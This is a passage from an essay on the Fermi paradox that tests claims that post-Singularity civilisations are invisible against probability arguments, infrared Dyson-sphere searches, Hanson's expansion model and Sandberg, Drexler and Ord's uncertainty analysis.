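Unlike Vinge, Smart claims to know where all superhuman minds will end up, so his hypothesis at least makes predictions.

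The analogy with biology is weak on its most important point, the cause of similar development. Twins develop alike because they share a genome shaped by natural selection over many generations. Civilisations share the laws of physics but have no common genome. Physics may well favour small, dense computers, but a civilisation that had built one could still use the energy of other stars to build more. To stay invisible, it would also have to leave almost everything outside its own small region alone.

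### An explanation for everyone

A theory that explains the silence by alien behaviour has to hold for nearly all alien civilisations. Ćirković, following Brin, calls this requirement *non-exclusivity*, meaning that a good explanation should rely on few independent causes. One old civilisation destroying itself in a nuclear war would not explain the silence, and the theory that they all do so requires the same accident to happen separately on every planet. A gamma-ray burst that sterilised much of the galaxy would be a better explanation, because a single event would account for many silent worlds.

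Suppose the galaxy has produced 10,000 civilisations and each has a 99 per cent chance of becoming invisible. About 100 would stay visible, and the chance that all 10,000 became invisible would be about one in $10^{44}$. For an even chance of a silent galaxy, each civilisation would need a 99.993 per cent chance of becoming invisible. The same reasoning applies to the factions within each civilisation, unless it is a singleton, meaning that a single authority controls it.

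This arithmetic doesn't apply when the civilisations' behaviour has a common cause. If physics made expansion impossible, or made inner space irresistible to any competent mind, 10,000 civilisations could behave alike without any coincidence. Anyone who argues that civilisations are invisible then has to name the cause, and the usual candidates conflict with the argument from instrumental convergence that civilisations would expand.

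The unpredictability of superhuman minds does not explain why post-Singularity civilisations would all stay quiet. Someone who knows nothing about what such a civilisation will do must still assign some probability to it doing something conspicuous, say one half. If there are 20 of these civilisations and they choose independently, the chance that all of them stay quiet is about one in a million. If they all follow the same unknown rule, the chance is one half, so silence is no more likely than conspicuous activity. A better explanation would have to predict that superintelligences will be quiet, which contradicts the claim that their behaviour is unknowable.

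Some weaker versions of the proposal are consistent. For example, post-Singularity civilisations might be unpredictable in most respects but reliably too efficient for us to notice. This version would need evidence about efficiency, and Vinge's claim about understanding would no longer support it.

### Searches for waste heat

A civilisation can hide its messages more easily than its waste heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) explains that this heat should emerge most naturally in the mid-infrared. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for it around stars. In current usage, a *Dyson sphere* is any collection of structures that captures a good part of a star's light, including a swarm of separate satellites. A star surrounded by one would look fainter than expected in visible light and brighter than expected in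 the infrared.

The search does not require a theory of how aliens think, because bodies at around 300 kelvins glow most strongly at a wavelength of about ten micrometres regardless of who built them.

*Project Hephaistos I* (2022) used data on about 100 million objects to limit how common partial Dyson spheres could be in the Milky Way. In the most favourable case, fewer than about one object in 100,000 could have one. In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Suazo and colleagues searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years for individual candidates. They picked seven, all small red stars whose extra infrared light matched what a partial Dyson sphere would produce.

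Most of the seven candidates now have a natural explanation. They were found in infrared images from the WISE satellite, which are so blurry that a star and a dusty galaxy far behind it can appear as one source. In 2025, the James Webb Space Telescope took much sharper images of candidates D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the extra infrared light came from a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. Radio astronomers had already traced candidate G's excess to a galaxy with an active black hole. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found significant contamination in B and C and suggestive evidence of it in A.

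That leaves F, for which archival images show no obvious contaminating source. This is weak evidence that there is none, because the same check found nothing obvious at D or E either. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, also examined the seven stars and three similar ones, and found nothing in their masses, sizes or compositions to set them apart from other red dwarfs.

The original team had estimated that background galaxies could account for only a few cases. Zackrisson and colleagues found a flaw in that estimate. It applied the chance of an accidental alignment only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, but some of those stars were detected only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Zackrisson and colleagues now think it entirely possible that such galaxies explain all seven cases.

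Other galaxies provide a broader test, since a civilisation that had spread through one would change its overall light. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) sets limits for 19,617 of them. For waste heat at 300 kelvins, at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 could contain a civilisation that turns 21 per cent or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat. The limit follows from the chance of missing every such civilisation in a sample of $N$ galaxies. If a fraction $f$ of galaxies had one, that chance would be $(1-f)^N$, which falls to 5 per cent when $f$ is about $3/N$.

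Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that this method can only set an upper limit on the heat and could never identify a real case. It also leaves out galaxies whose colours suggest intense star formation or an active black hole, though these might contain a civilisation. They searched only 129 galaxies but modelled the stars, dust and black hole of each one together. In 1,419 tests of their own method, they added varying amounts of artificial heat to the data, including none. In galaxies with little star formation, they could detect a civilisation that used 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. They could explain the light from all 129 galaxies without a civilisation.

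These results are strong evidence against the idea that galaxies full of energy-hungry civilisations are common, but much weaker evidence about civilisations that use modest amounts of energy. For the quiet galaxies without a dominant black hole, the typical upper limit was 0.3 per cent of the starlight. In a galaxy as bright as 30 billion Suns, that is the output of 90 million Suns. Corbet's civilisations, with technology only somewhat above ours, would be far too faint to detect.

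A civilisation could also make its heat harder to find by releasing it at a lower temperature, but this takes a lot of material. A surface at 30 kelvins gives off a ten-thousandth as much heat as the same area at 300, so the radiators would need 10,000 times the area to release the same heat. Curtis and colleagues describe an earlier search of about three million galaxies that found none wrapped in very cold shells. A civilisation could instead store the energy, beam it away or stay dormant until the universe cools. Each is possible, but these options could explain why we see no large civilisations only if nearly all of them chose one.

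### Expansion that nobody sees coming

The silence is more informative if, as Bostrom forecast in 1998, a superintelligence would expand at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At 90 per cent of that speed, a wave of probes would cross the Milky Way in a little over 100,000 years. If any earlier civilisation in our galaxy had started such a wave more than a few hundred thousand years ago, its machines would very probably be here. So either no civilisation did, or the machines arrived and left our solar system looking untouched.

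Fast expansion, though, makes it less surprising that we see no distant civilisations. Suppose one starts a billion light years away and spreads at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from its start reaches us after a billion years, and its probes arrive only 111 million years later. At half the speed of light, we could watch it approach for a billion years. Fast expanders are therefore visible for only a short time before they arrive, and afterwards there may be no young civilisation left to observe them.

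In 2021, Hanson and three colleagues built this effect into a model of "loud" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they fill and prevent newcomers from arising there. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so if their planets can support life, humans have appeared surprisingly early. The model starts from this puzzle and offers a possible explanation, which is that any civilisation has to arise before loud ones take the space. Hanson and his colleagues estimated that loud civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

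The model is consistent with a silent sky and doesn't assume that civilisations hide, but it depends on the premise that humans appeared unusually early. If the planets of small, long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, humans are not especially early and there is less need for a deadline to explain our timing. The model also gives little support to the idea that the galaxy is full of quiet civilisations. Even one other quiet civilisation in our galaxy's whole history would be likely only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of them ever turned loud.

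### Perhaps nobody is there

All these explanations assume that many civilisations are missing. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the expectation of many civilisations comes from mishandling uncertainty. They illustrate the mistake with nine factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at a star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Someone who uses the average, 0.1, for every factor gets a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means about 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is less than one in $10^{43}$.

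If one instead draws each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average number of civilisations is the same as before, but in many draws a few factors are very small at once, which makes their product tiny. Using a single best guess for each factor leaves out those cases.

The ranges are far wider for the real Drake equation, especially for the origin of life. Nobody knows how often suitable chemicals turn into something that can evolve, and Sandberg and colleagues think the uncertainty covers at least 200 powers of ten. Their simulation gives an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32. So before looking at the sky, we should think it about as likely as not that we are alone in the galaxy. The table shows how different kinds of silence change the figures.

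| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisations running whole galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has reached our region | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence is very weak evidence because searchers have examined so few stars. We also see no settlers, which is strong evidence, but only if settlement is possible and we would recognise it.

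The proposal that advanced civilisations are unrecognisable enters this calculation as a chance that the whole search fails for a common reason. It can weaken or cancel the evidence from silence, but it is not a reason to think that anyone is there. Suppose someone initially gives a 10 per cent chance to the idea that we could not recognise any settlers. Using the figures in the table, that person should think it about 91 per cent likely that we are alone in the galaxy after accounting for the lack of visible settlers, instead of 99.6 per cent. Starting at 50 per cent gives 68 per cent. Someone certain of the idea should stay at the calculation's starting figure of 52 per cent, because silence would then be no evidence either way.

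The weakest part of the argument is the enormous range for the origin of life. Ćirković, by contrast, regards life's rapid appearance on the young Earth as strong evidence that life is common. Sandberg and colleagues reply that this evidence is subject to a selection effect. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, observers will exist only on planets where life began early, so we would see an early start even if life were extremely rare. I find this reply convincing, but it shows only that life might be rare. The 52 per cent reflects our ignorance, and one good discovery in biology could change it a lot.

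Their result also helps show what can be inferred about the Singularity from silence. The number of visible civilisations depends on how many arise, how many pass a Singularity and how many of those do something conspicuous. Silence lowers the estimate of that number, mostly by lowering the estimate of whichever factor people know least about. In the simulation, the lack of settlement cuts the typical estimate for the origin of life by a factor of about $10^{37}$ and leaves the typical lifetime of a civilisation at about a million years. On these assumptions, the empty sky is very little evidence that civilisations destroy themselves, that they fail to reach a Singularity, or that Bostrom was wrong about expansion.

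### Observations that would separate the theories

Finding a second, independent origin of life, whether on Mars or through the atmospheres of several distant planets, would be among the most useful discoveries because it would rule out many of the estimates that make life almost impossibly rare. Sandberg and colleagues found that their conclusion holds as long as the uncertainty about the early steps covers more than about seven powers of ten. With less uncertainty, silence would start to be strong evidence against civilisations that are both long-lived and visible, and it would become more likely that civilisations hide, destroy themselves or have only modest technology. If astronomers examined thousands of promising planets and found no life, the case that we are alone would be stronger.

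Finding several young civilisations and no old ones would favour Garrett and Smart, who both expect civilisations to be visible only briefly, but it would favour self-destruction just as much. To distinguish withdrawal from self-destruction, astronomers would need to find out what lies around the older stars. Working machines that emit almost nothing would support withdrawal, while abandoned ones would suggest collapse, though neither would be easy to detect from Earth.

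One confirmed case of artificial heat on the scale of a galaxy would refute the strict form of Smart's claim, along with any other theory in which invisibility is universal. Curtis and colleagues describe checking a candidate by comparing its infrared glow with how much the light from its gas is reddened. Ordinary dust that glows in the infrared also reddens that light, but heat from machines need not, so a galaxy with a strong infrared glow and little reddening would deserve a closer look. They recommend starting with the outskirts of galaxies that form few stars. In Hanson's model, if loud civilisations expand more slowly than he thinks, we should see very large round regions where the galaxies look altered, with sharp edges that cut across natural structures.

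A Singularity on Earth would provide another kind of evidence. If superhuman astronomers found civilisations in our old data that we had overlooked, Garrett would be right that the limit lay in us. If they searched with much better instruments and physics and still found nothing, it would be much harder to believe that the sky is full of minds we are too simple to recognise.
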